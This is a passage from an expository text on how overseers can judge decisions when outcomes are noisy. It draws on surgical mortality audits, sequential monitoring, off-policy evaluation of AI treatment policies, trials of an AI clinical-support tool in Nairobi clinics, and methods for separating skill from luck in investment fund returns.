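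### Why stronger treatments can look worse

Statisticians write Y(1) for the result a patient would have with a treatment and Y(0) for the result without it. The effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), but one of the two is always unknown. An overseer therefore has to compare different patients, but doctors don't choose treatments at random. They give stronger treatments to sicker patients, who are more likely to die anyway. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment (the indication) also affects the result.

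Here is an invented example with 2,000 patients:

| | Strong drug | Standard drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 240 of 800 die (30%) | 80 of 200 die (40%) |
| Mild cases | 10 of 200 die (5%) | 48 of 800 die (6%) |
| All cases | 250 of 1,000 die (25%) | 128 of 1,000 die (12.8%) |

The strong drug is better for both kinds of patient, yet patients who take it die about twice as often as those who take the standard one. An overseer who knows how severe each case was can correct for this by calculating the death rate if everyone took the same drug. Half of the patients are severe cases, so 17.5% of all patients would die on the strong drug and 23% on the standard one. If the hospital never recorded severity, the overseer has only the misleading bottom row, and adding more patients without recording severity won't help.

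Even a perfect comparison of groups doesn't settle whether a drug made the difference for a particular patient. Among severe cases, the strong drug may save 10 patients in every 100 and harm nobody, or it may save 40 who would have died on the standard drug and kill 30 who would have lived. Both possibilities produce the same death rates. For a severe patient who took the strong drug and survived, the chance that the drug made the difference could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 57%. A court awarding compensation might need a more exact figure. An overseer grading the prescription doesn't, because if the doctor knew only that the case was severe, the strong drug was the better choice, with a survival rate ten percentage points higher.

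### An outcome audit, step by step

An auditor first defines the outcome by specifying which patients count, which event to measure, and by when it must occur. The time limit can greatly change the measured death rate. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) reports British figures in which 2.4% of patients died within 30 days of surgery for cancer of the stomach or oesophagus, and 4.5% within 90 days. An audit that stops at 30 days misses nearly half of the deaths within 90 days.

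The auditor next builds a model of expected risk, using data from past patients to estimate how likely each new patient is to die under average care, given factors such as age, diagnosis and other illnesses. This is a value estimate made before the decision, like the ones in poker and football. The model should include only facts from before the treatment. If a surgeon cuts an artery and the model counts heavy bleeding as a risk factor, the patient's expected risk rises, and the adjustment treats harm from the surgeon's mistake as risk the patient already had.

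The auditor then adds up the expected risks and compares the total with the deaths that occurred. Suppose surgeon A operated on 100 patients:

| Patients | Expected risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 60 low-risk | 1% | 0.6 |
| 30 medium-risk | 5% | 1.5 |
| 10 high-risk | 20% | 2.0 |
| Total: 100 | | 4.1 |

If 8 patients died, the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 8/4.1, or about 1.95. Surgeon B lost 3 of 100 low-risk patients when one death was expected, so Surgeon B's death rate is lower but the ratio is worse, at 3.

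The fourth step is to set an alarm limit, because chance alone can change the ratio a lot. A surgeon who gave average care to surgeon A's patients would lose 8 or more of them about 4.6% of the time. Many audits allow a false alarm for about 2.5% of average surgeons. That sets surgeon A's limit at 9 deaths, so 8 deaths don't trigger an alarm even though they are nearly twice the expected number. A surgeon who doubled every patient's risk would reach 9 deaths only about 45% of the time. Surgeon B's 3 deaths don't trigger an alarm either, since an average surgeon would lose at least that many of the same patients about 8% of the time.

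Newspapers often skip this step. The statistician Spiegelhalter (2013) points out that England's hospital death ratios compare each trust (a hospital or group of hospitals) with the recent national average, so about half of all trusts should have more deaths than expected at any time. In 2012, 80 of 142 did. A BBC report nevertheless described trusts with higher than expected mortality as outliers.

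The last step is to review the cases behind an alarm. A document published by the Thirlwall Inquiry, a British public inquiry into events at a neonatal unit, describes an analysis of deaths among the elderly patients of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors set off the alarm. Eleven of them worked in areas with more care homes than average, which explained the deaths. The assessors could find no explanation for the twelfth, Harold Shipman, who had been murdering his patients. The review in effect corrected for care homes, which the risk model had left out. Without that review, an overseer who took the alarm as proof of wrongdoing would have been wrong about eleven of the twelve doctors.

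### Watching results as they arrive

An annual audit can leave a dangerous surgeon at work for months after the evidence is sufficient. Hospitals can instead update a running score after each patient, using a relative of the sequential test that chess programmers use. *Debate: what is the best method to monitor surgical performance?* gives the formula for one version, the risk-adjusted cumulative sum. If a patient's expected risk is p, and the auditor wants to detect odds of death R times as high as expected, the score changes by

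ln[R / (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient dies, and

ln[1 / (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient survives.

With R = 2, the death of a patient who had a 2% risk adds 0.67 to the score, and survival subtracts 0.02. For a patient with a 30% risk, death adds 0.43 and survival subtracts 0.26. It takes about 34 low-risk survivals to offset one low-risk death, but fewer than two high-risk survivals to offset one high-risk death. The score never drops below zero, so a surgeon's good years can't hide a later decline. But this also means that even an average surgeon will eventually set off a false alarm, and the hospital has to choose how often it can tolerate one.

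*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a similar method to two British scandals: the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where too many babies died after heart surgery, and the Shipman case. With Bristol's records from 1984 to 1995, the test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart operations was published. Police arrested Shipman in 1998. For his patients aged 65 and over, the test could have raised an alarm in 1985, but with a different data source and comparison group it would have done so only in 1997. The same test found nothing unusual about a team of heart surgeons in London.

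These results show that monitoring can catch a bad policy years early when the harm is large and the comparison is sound. But Spiegelhalter and colleagues already knew where the problems were. The twelve-year gap between the two Shipman dates also shows how much the result depends on the estimate of normal risk, and in Bristol the alarm could not be raised until figures from elsewhere were available. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) wrote in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that adapting these industrial methods to doctors would raise tricky issues.

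*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes a later test, not prompted by a known scandal, on 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts. In 83 yearly hospital records, the automated method raised six alerts at three hospitals, while the state had identified five cases of unusually high mortality at two hospitals in its own reports. The method seems to work about as well as a careful annual report, at least for a common operation.

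### Most surgeons have too few patients

England began publishing death rates for individual surgeons in ten specialties in 2013. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013) summarises calculations by Kate Walker and colleagues of how many surgeons operate often enough for these figures to reveal poor performance. A heart surgeon does about 100 operations a year, but a bowel cancer surgeon typically does only about 10. Over three years, about three-quarters of heart and hip fracture surgeons did enough operations, compared with only 17% of bowel cancer surgeons and 9% of surgeons operating on the oesophagus or stomach. The typical bowel cancer surgeon would have to do ten times as many operations for one year of results to identify even six out of ten poor performers.

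Harrison and colleagues reached similar conclusions from the published figures. The median surgeon had 55 bowel cancer operations on record, and the national death rate was 3%. A surgeon with three times that death rate would have had about a 20% chance of crossing the alarm limit. Raising that chance to 90% would take more than 200 operations. Thyroid and weight-loss surgery kill fewer than 1 patient in 1,000, so a surgeon could work a whole career without doing enough of these operations to give a good chance of detecting a death rate five times the average.

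An acceptable result is therefore very weak evidence about the surgeon. Suppose 5% of bowel surgeons have triple the normal death rate, and the audit flags 20% of them and 2.5% of the others. A surgeon who passes still has a 4.1% chance of being one of the dangerous ones, hardly less than the 5% chance before the audit. A flagged surgeon has about a 30% chance. Across the six types of operation that Harrison and colleagues examined, the official audits had found all but one surgeon acceptable.

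Hospitals have more patients than surgeons do, but often still not enough. Dimick and colleagues (2004) calculated how many cases a US hospital would need over three years to reveal a death rate twice the national average:

| Operation | Cases needed | Hospitals with enough cases |
|---|---|---|
| Heart bypass | 219 | 90% |
| Craniotomy (opening the skull) | 64 | 33% |
| Heart surgery in children | 138 | 25% |
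| Repair of abdominal aortic aneurysm | 195 | 8% |
| Removal of part of the pancreas | 86 | 2% |
| Removal of part of the oesophagus | 77 | 1% |
| Hip replacement | 2,668 | under 1% |

Judging a hospital by its patients' deaths takes fewer cases when the operation is dangerous, but hospitals perform dangerous operations less often. Hip replacement is common, but its national death rate is only 0.3%, so deaths are almost no help in judging a hospital's quality.

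Pooling helps if the question is about a type of hospital. *Influence of Facility Size on Perioperative Outcomes in Minimally Invasive Esophagectomy* covers 14,152 cancer operations in Japan. As a group, hospitals with fewer than 10 cases a year had 1.37 times the expected deaths, while the busiest hospitals had 0.62 times. The confidence intervals are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. But the 487 hospitals in the first group averaged only 11 patients and about 0.14 expected deaths each. One death gives such a hospital a ratio of about 7 and no deaths gives it a ratio of zero, so neither ratio means much. *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* explains that this is also why small hospitals are overrepresented at both the top and the bottom of league tables.

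Statisticians measure this problem using reliability, the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between surgeons rather than chance. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* reports that an analysis of 2,724 physicians in Illinois found a median reliability of 0.1. At that reliability, the best estimate of a surgeon's true rate lies only a tenth of the way from the average to the surgeon's recorded rate. If a surgeon's recorded complication rate is five points above average, the best estimate of their true rate is half a point above average.

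Publishing results can also change surgeons' decisions. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a survey of New York heart surgeons in which 66% said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The state would publish only the bypass patient's outcome. Good risk adjustment should remove the reason to refuse such patients, since a high expected risk protects the surgeon's ratio, but the survey suggests that many surgeons don't trust it to do so. If a surgeon turns away a patient whom an operation would probably have helped, that bad decision never appears in the surgical death rate.

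### Checking the treatment instead of the death

When there are too few patients to judge care by outcomes, reviewers can check whether patients received treatments known to work. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, compared these two approaches for heart attacks. Large trials had shown that aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs and two other kinds of drug save lives. They estimated that using all of these drugs optimally would cut the death rate from 30% to 14%.

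They then imagined two hospitals with identical patients. Hospital A uses none of these treatments and 30% of its patients die. Hospital B uses them 31% of the time and 25% die. To show the difference by comparing deaths, an overseer would need about 1,350 patients from each hospital, or three years of admissions, but comparing treatment records would take only 27 from each. If hospital B's death rate were 29%, the overseer would need 73 years of data on deaths or four months of treatment records.

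These figures probably overstate how informative death rates are, because Mant and Hicks assumed perfect risk adjustment and generous treatment effects. But they also left out anything that no trial had tested, such as the skill of the resuscitation team. If such factors matter a lot, death rates are more informative than the comparison suggests.

Auditing treatment records takes so few patients because earlier trials already measured whether the treatments work. Researchers followed thousands of patients to learn that aspirin saves lives, and an auditor who checks a chart for aspirin is reusing their results. This works only for treatments that someone has already tested, so it doesn't help when a superhuman system recommends a new one.

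A broader alternative is to ask experienced doctors to read the records of patients who died. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) had 67 doctors review 3,400 deaths, 100 from each of 34 English trusts. The reviewers judged 123 deaths (3.6%) more likely than not to have been avoidable, and only four definitely avoidable.

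Hogan and colleagues then compared these judgements with the trusts' official death ratios, in which 100 means as many deaths as expected. The share of deaths that were avoidable was only about 0.3 percentage points higher in a trust with a ratio of 115 than in one with 105 (95% interval −0.2 to 0.7), so there may be no relationship at all. This is unsurprising, because if 3.6% of deaths are avoidable, a hospital that doubled its avoidable deaths would raise its ratio only from 100 to about 104. Ordinary differences between patients easily hide a change of that size.

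The case reviews are also an imperfect standard. When two doctors read the same record, their agreement on avoidability was 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and knowing that the patient died may have influenced their judgement. According to Hogan and colleagues, high reliability would require at least five reviewers per record. The reviewers could also have looked up each trust's ratio, which would have made the relationship look stronger than it was.

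The British government nevertheless planned to rank hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year. In *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) considered the plan unsuitable for classifying hospitals, partly because reviewers can't reliably tell whether any one death was avoidable. The sample is also too small. With about 140 trusts, each would have about 14 deaths reviewed, and at Hogan and colleagues' rate, an average of half a death per trust would be avoidable. Record review is better suited to finding out what went wrong in a case than to comparing hospitals.

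### Evaluating an AI policy on other doctors' patients

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well an AI system's treatment recommendations would work before anyone tries them on patients. It uses records of patients treated under a different policy. The usual method, importance weighting, gives more weight to patients whose treatment the AI system would have been more likely to choose.

Take the clinic where doctors toss a coin between the 90% drug and the 80% drug, and a new policy that always prescribes the 90% drug. Half of the recorded patients received what the new policy would have given them. They count double and the others count zero, so the weighted average is the new policy's cure rate. For a series of decisions, a patient's weight is

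w = [p_new(a₁|s₁) / p_old(a₁|s₁)] × [p_new(a₂|s₂) / p_old(a₂|s₂)] × …

with one ratio for each decision. Evaluators often divide by the sum of the weights to reduce the noise, at the cost of a small bias.

The trouble is that most weights become tiny or zero as the series gets longer. The effective sample size,

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

gives the number of equally weighted patients that would be about as informative. Suppose there are 10,000 patients, the new policy always recommends one treatment, and doctors choose that treatment with the same probability each time:

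| How often doctors choose the recommended treatment | Effective sample with 5 decisions | Effective sample with 18 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 5,900 | about 1,500 |
| 70% | about 1,700 | about 16 |
| 50% | about 310 | fewer than 1 |

A policy can only be much better than doctors if it disagrees with them, but each disagreement leaves fewer patients whose records can be used to evaluate it. If no doctor ever made the recommended choice in some situation, the records can't show what would have followed. Calculating the weights also requires knowing how likely each doctor was to choose each treatment, given everything the doctor saw. If doctors responded to something missing from the database, such as how ill the patient looked, confounding by indication returns.

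The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors). The developers used records from two large US databases. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and let the system choose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours, for up to 72 hours. The system learned from a single final result, whether the patient survived. Its policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions under importance weighting, and patients died least often when their doctors happened to give the doses it recommended.

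The second finding is weaker than it sounds. Doctors tend to give unusual doses to unusually sick patients, so patients who received ordinary doses would probably survive more often even if the recommendations were worthless. The problem shown in the table applies to the first finding, because 72 hours contain 18 decisions.

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), co-written by three of the AI Clinician's developers, describes both kinds of problem. It discusses a learned sepsis policy that recommended little treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The training data therefore contained many deaths after aggressive treatment and almost no examples of light treatment, so the algorithm favored light treatment. A doctor can spot this error immediately because the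 recommendation is absurd, but an overseer might mistake the same kind of error in a less obvious situation for superhuman insight.

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when doctors should add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients already on norepinephrine. Their system recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, typically 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. In patients from other hospitals, the odds of dying were about 19% lower when doctors had done what the system would have recommended, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

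Limiting the system to one drug makes the evaluation much more credible, because the system has fewer ways to disagree with the doctors. The rule is also simple enough for doctors to examine. But doctors usually reserve vasopressin for patients who are getting worse, and the study can adjust only for what the hospitals recorded. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no clear reduction in deaths, although they didn't test this rule. The study gives a good reason to run a trial of the rule, but it isn't yet strong enough to justify criticising a doctor who waited to start the drug.

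### Trials that measured both errors and patients

A randomised trial removes confounding by indication because it assigns treatment by chance. Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, show that such a trial still needs many patients. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and an internship. AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the officers' notes during each visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must look at a red warning but can overrule it.

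*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain.

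Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. Combined with the 13% reduction, this implies that reviewers found treatment errors in roughly 55% of visits without the tool. Yet only about 4% of the patients seen without it said they weren't feeling better. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician does, so an overseer who judged these decisions by recovery would approve nearly all of them, including most of the bad ones.

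The reviewers rated care from the notes alone, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 do the rating, its ratings showed an even larger benefit, with 22% fewer treatment errors. But GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the model behind the tool, so the two may apply some of the same standards for good care.

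*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI decision support tool and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Reviewers read the notes of 2,000 visits. The odds that they rated a diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for a treatment plan were 71% higher. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

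Even in a randomised trial, risk adjustment can reverse the direction of a small difference. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the raw failure rate was higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The trial randomised clinical officers rather than patients, so some clinics had very uneven groups. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The raw rates therefore partly reflect differences between clinics. The estimates within individual clinics favoured the tool in 14 of 16, though each was very uncertain.

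The best estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 patients in each group, by the formula for comparing two success rates, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The trial had fewer than half as many. Agweyu and colleagues report that a study of rarer events such as hospital admission or death, of which there were 33 in the whole trial, would need more than 100,000 patients. They decided not to extend the trial.

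The trial makes a large benefit from the better-rated decisions unlikely, but a small one is still quite plausible. A reduction of five failures per 1,000 would be worth having from a tool that costs four cents per patient. However, there is some reason to doubt the ratings, because Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in specific actions such as correct antibiotic use or treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, though.

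The trial also tests the combined policy of a clinician with an adviser, which can be much worse than the adviser's own. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified 72% of the time. A null result for patients could therefore mean that the advice was of little help, that clinicians used it too little, or that the trial was too small.

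A single case can still be informative when something other than the final result confirms the decision. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. Njeri, the clinical officer, credits AI Consult with helping to catch it and says that on any other day the child "would have just gone home". A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. The referral was a good decision whether or not the child recovers, and the overseer can know this because a specialist could check the diagnosis within weeks. That check would not be available for a diagnosis that only the AI could make.

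## Judging investment decisions from profit and loss

Someone overseeing investments can look up how the rejected option turned out, which a doctor can't do. If a fund manager buys one company's shares instead of another's, anyone can check later what both were worth, provided the manager's trades were too small to move the prices. Results also arrive daily and are measured in money. But share prices move so much for unforeseeable reasons that a manager's skill can remain in doubt even after decades.

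### Splitting a return into decisions

Clients usually compare a fund's return with a benchmark, such as a stock market index. Performance attribution divides the difference, called the excess return, among the manager's decisions. Bacon (2019), in *Performance Attribution*, traces the basic technique to a British working group that reported in 1972. The group imagined a fund that held the manager's mix of sectors but earned the index's return in each. The difference between this fund's return and the benchmark's comes from the manager's choice of sectors, and the rest of the excess return comes from the choice of shares within them.

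The most common version for share portfolios takes its name from Gary Brinson, who published it with two colleagues in 1986. For each sector i, W is the benchmark's weight and b is its return, while w and r are the portfolio's weight and return:

allocation = Σ (wᵢ − Wᵢ) × bᵢ

selection = Σ Wᵢ × (rᵢ − bᵢ)

interaction = Σ (wᵢ − Wᵢ) × (rᵢ − bᵢ)

Suppose the benchmark is half technology and half utilities, and the manager holds 70% technology and 30% utilities:

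| | Benchmark weight and return | Portfolio weight and return | Allocation | Selection | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 50%, 10% | 70%, 9% | +2.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Utilities | 50%, 2% | 30%, 3% | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Total | 6.0% | 7.2% | +1.6 | 0 | −0.4 |

The portfolio beat the benchmark by 1.2 points. The choice of sectors added 1.6 points, and the choice of shares added nothing overall, because poor picks in technology cancelled good ones in utilities. The remaining −0.4 points came from interaction, which Leerink's *Multi-Period Performance Attribution* describes as the combined effect of making both kinds of decision at once. Interaction was negative because the manager put extra money into technology, where the picks were worse.

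Analysts can divide the same 1.2 points in other ways. The 1972 method has no interaction term, so it attributes the missing 0.4 points to share selection. The formulas above subtract 0.4 points for holding fewer utilities, although utilities were the weaker sector. The Brinson–Fachler model, which Bacon and Wright (2019) teach alongside the original in *Return Attribution*, compares each sector's return with the whole benchmark's 6%. It attributes 0.8 points to holding more technology and 0.8 to holding fewer utilities.

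All of these versions account for where the profit arose, but they don't show whether the choice behind it was wise. Each effect combines what Pan and Schölkopf would call skill and luck, so the manager would have earned the same +1.6 by picking the technology sector with a coin toss. To judge the decision, an overseer needs to know what returns and risks were reasonable to expect from the two sectors at the time. If the evidence then favoured utilities, overweighting technology was a bad decision even though it made money.

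Attribution can assign results to decisions that nobody made. A manager who chooses shares one at a time and happens to end up with 70% in technology never made an allocation decision. The CFA Institute's *Guide for Best Practices in Return Attribution Reporting* (2025), a consultation draft, therefore recommends showing only effects that reflect the investment strategy. It also says firms should not choose flattering time periods or present their best-performing portfolio as representative.

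Allocation effects are also hard to judge when a manager simply prefers one sector. If a manager has held 70% technology for ten years, the ten annual allocation effects all result from one decision. In *Performance Attribution*, Hsu, Kalesnik and Myers (2010) call the existing methods incomplete and split the allocation effect further to separate well-timed changes from a standing preference.

### Changing the benchmark

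If the benchmark in the example had been 70% technology and 30% utilities, it would have returned 7.6%. The portfolio would then have fallen 0.4 points short, and the manager would have got no credit for choosing technology. An overseer should therefore choose the benchmark before the results are known. CFA Institute advises firms with no appropriate benchmark not to present return attribution. It also warns against comparing a fund's total return with an index that leaves out dividends, because that makes the fund's performance look better than it was.

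Risk can change the verdict too. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Luck versus Skill*, point out that a fund can earn higher returns by borrowing or by buying shares that rise and fall more than the market. This takes no skill, because investors could borrow and buy an index fund themselves. Analysts measure a fund's sensitivity to the market by its beta. A fund with a beta of 1.3 tends to rise 1.3% when the market rises 1%, and to fall 1.3% when it falls 1%. What remains after allowing for beta is alpha:

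alpha = (fund return − risk-free return) − beta × (market return − risk-free return).

Suppose the market returns 10%, safe government bills return 2%, and a fund with a beta of 1.3 returns 12%. The fund beat the market by two points, but its alpha is 10 − 1.3 × 8 = −0.4 points. An investor who had borrowed to buy the index would have earned more at the same market risk.

Researchers usually adjust for other patterns in returns too. The three-factor model of Eugene Fama and Kenneth French adjusts for the market's return and for the differences in return between small and large companies and between shares that are cheap and expensive relative to their accounting value. A fourth factor covers momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well.

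Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, object that this relies on hindsight. Researchers discovered many of these patterns long after the first funds in the data had started, and the factor portfolios ignore trading costs. A manager who bought cheap small companies before the strategy was widely known had found something valuable, but gets no credit for it under the factor model. They instead compare funds with the index funds that the investment company Vanguard sold at the time. They admit that choosing Vanguard is somewhat arbitrary, but it seems right to judge a decision against alternatives that were available when it was made. A manager who buys cheap small companies today deserves less credit because anyone can now buy that strategy cheaply.

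### How many years it takes to show skill

The information ratio is a fund's average annual excess return divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A manager who beats the benchmark by 2 points in an average year, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has a ratio of 0.5. The standard error of the average shrinks with the square root of time, so

t ≈ information ratio × √years,

where t is the number of standard errors between the average and zero. Researchers conventionally want a t of about 2. With a ratio of 0.5, that takes 16 years. Even this is optimistic, because a manager whose true ratio is 0.5 has only about an even chance of reaching 2 by then. An 80% chance, the standard used earlier for comparing win rates, takes about 31 years.

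Checking the fund daily instead of yearly doesn't help. There are about 250 trading days in a year, so the overseer gets 250 times as many results, but the average gain in each is 250 times smaller while the noise is only about 16 times smaller. The lower ratio of gain to noise in each result exactly cancels the benefit of having more results.

More decisions do help. Richard Grinold's "fundamental law of active management", from 1989, is an approximation that links the ratio to the number of bets a manager makes:

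information ratio ≈ skill per bet × √(independent bets per year).

Skill per bet is the correlation between the manager's forecasts and what then happens. A correlation of 0.05 is equivalent to winning 52.5% of even-money bets, and a manager with that much skill needs 1,600 independent bets to show it. That takes 16 years at 100 bets a year, which gives a ratio of 0.5, and 1,600 years at one bet a year, which gives a ratio of 0.05. A trading system that makes 1,600 independent bets in a year could show the same skill in a year.

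An overseer can use profits to judge whether a system is good at a type of small, frequent decision, but can learn almost nothing from them about one large bet, such as moving a third of a pension fund into gold, even if it doubles the fund's money. The overseer also has to avoid counting investments that depend on the same prediction as separate bets. Someone who invests in 100 technology companies because they expect spending on AI to rise has made something close to a single bet.

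### Luck and skill across thousands of funds

Among thousands of funds, some will have excellent records by luck. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested whether there are more excellent records than luck would produce. They took 3,156 actively managed US stock funds from January 1984 to September 2006 and estimated each fund's alpha and its t-statistic. Then they subtracted each fund's alpha from its monthly returns, leaving funds with realistic ups and downs but no skill. In each of 10,000 runs, they drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the data, allowing repeats, and estimated every alpha again. They used the same months for all the funds in a run because funds tend to do well or badly together.

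These are the t values at several points in the ranking, using the three-factor model:

| Position among funds | Simulated funds with zero alpha | Real funds after fees and expenses | Real funds before fees and expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
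| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

Fama and French compared real funds with simulated funds whose managers had just enough skill to cover their costs. After expenses, the real funds did worse at almost every percentile. Those near the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year for as long as they were in the data, but the simulated funds at that percentile usually did even better. Fama and French conclude that most of these admired managers probably can't cover their costs.

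Before expenses, there are more very good and very bad funds than luck alone would produce, so some managers have skill and some lower their funds' returns. Fama and French estimate that true alphas have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, which would put about 16% of funds above 1.25% and about 2% above 2.5%.

This evidence is much weaker for any one manager than for managers as a group. Before expenses, 5% of real funds had a t above 2.04, compared with about 2.5% of simulated funds. Up to half of the managers who passed the usual test of significance could therefore have passed by luck. One year's ranking is much weaker evidence still. In *Sorting Luck From Skill*, Swedroe reports Bradford Cornell's estimate that about 92% of the variation in funds' annual performance is noise. That leaves a reliability of about 0.08, close to the 0.1 found for physicians in Illinois.

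Estimates of skill depend a good deal on the method of simulation. An earlier study by Kosowski and colleagues (2006) simulated each fund separately and found many more skilled managers than Fama and French did. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on artificial data with a known amount of skill. With 186 funds over five years and no skill, a test that should give false alarms 10% of the time gave them 20% to 29% of the time with the method of Kosowski and colleagues, and 3% to 8% of the time with that of Fama and French. Fama and French's method redraws months at random, which can leave a short-lived fund with very few results and sometimes produces huge t values by accident. Real funds then look unremarkable in comparison, and the test can miss managers with alphas above 10% a year. After correcting for this, Harvey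 and Liu find an amount of skill between the two earlier estimates.

For British funds, the choice of method makes less difference. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (2016) reports that, before fees, 95% of managers did no better than luck under one method and 100% under the other.

Berk and van Binsbergen find more skill partly because they measure the money a manager extracts from the market, which they calculate by multiplying the fund's excess return before fees by its size. Their example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years he beat the benchmark by 2% a month with about $40 million, and in his last five by 0.2% a month with assets that grew to over $10 billion. His early success looks like luck when judged by percentage returns, but the amount he extracted rose from less than $1 million a month to over $20 million.

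Across 5,974 funds, the average fund added about $3.2 million in value a year compared with Vanguard's index funds. But the median fund lost about $240,000 a year, and only 43% added any value, so a minority of large funds produced the gains. The strongest evidence for skill is that funds that had added more value in the past kept adding more than the others for up to ten years, which shouldn't happen through luck alone.

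The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Fama and French ask whether investors gain, while Berk and van Binsbergen ask whether managers do. If investors keep adding money to a skilled manager's fund until it is too big to beat the market by more than its fees, they gain nothing from the manager's skill. Fama and French reject this account because they find that investors in active funds lose about 1% a year. However, Berk and van Binsbergen find no clear loss when they compare funds with Vanguard's, so part of the disagreement comes from the benchmark. For an overseer, the return before fees is a better measure of decision quality than the return after fees, because the fee isn't an investment decision.

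### The best of many strategies

Fund managers are at least limited in number. A computer can test thousands of trading strategies on past prices in an afternoon, and its owner may show an overseer only the best one. Investors usually compare strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Over five years, the annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy varies by chance with a standard error of about 1/√5, or 0.45. The best of N independent worthless strategies can be expected to score about

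0.45 × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(eN))],

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 100 strategies, this comes to about 1.1. Someone who saw only the winner would calculate a t of about 2.5 and think it was skilled.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed in 2014, uses this expected best score as the benchmark instead of zero. Suppose the winner's Sharpe ratio is 1.5. With a benchmark of zero, a worthless strategy would score lower than that more than 99.9% of the time. With a benchmark of 1.1, the figure drops to about 80%, well short of the usual 95% threshold. The full formula also lowers this percentage when returns include rare large losses, as they do for strategies that earn steadily and then collapse.

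The adjustment only works if the overseer knows how many strategies someone tried. Stockfish's developers limit the number of attempts at one idea for the same reason, and can enforce the limit because every test is on public record. An AI system that searches for strategies should keep a similar log, including the failures. Many of the attempts will be slight variations of each other, so the effective number of trials is smaller than the number in the log, and someone has to estimate it.

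### Comparing real sales with random ones

Even a fund with clear skill can be bad at one type of decision. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) studied 783 portfolios, worth about $573 million on average, that professionals managed for pension funds and similar clients between 2000 and 2016. The managers were good by the usual measure, beating their benchmarks by about 2.6% a year. A Brinson report would have put most of that excess return under selection, which combines the effects of buying and selling.

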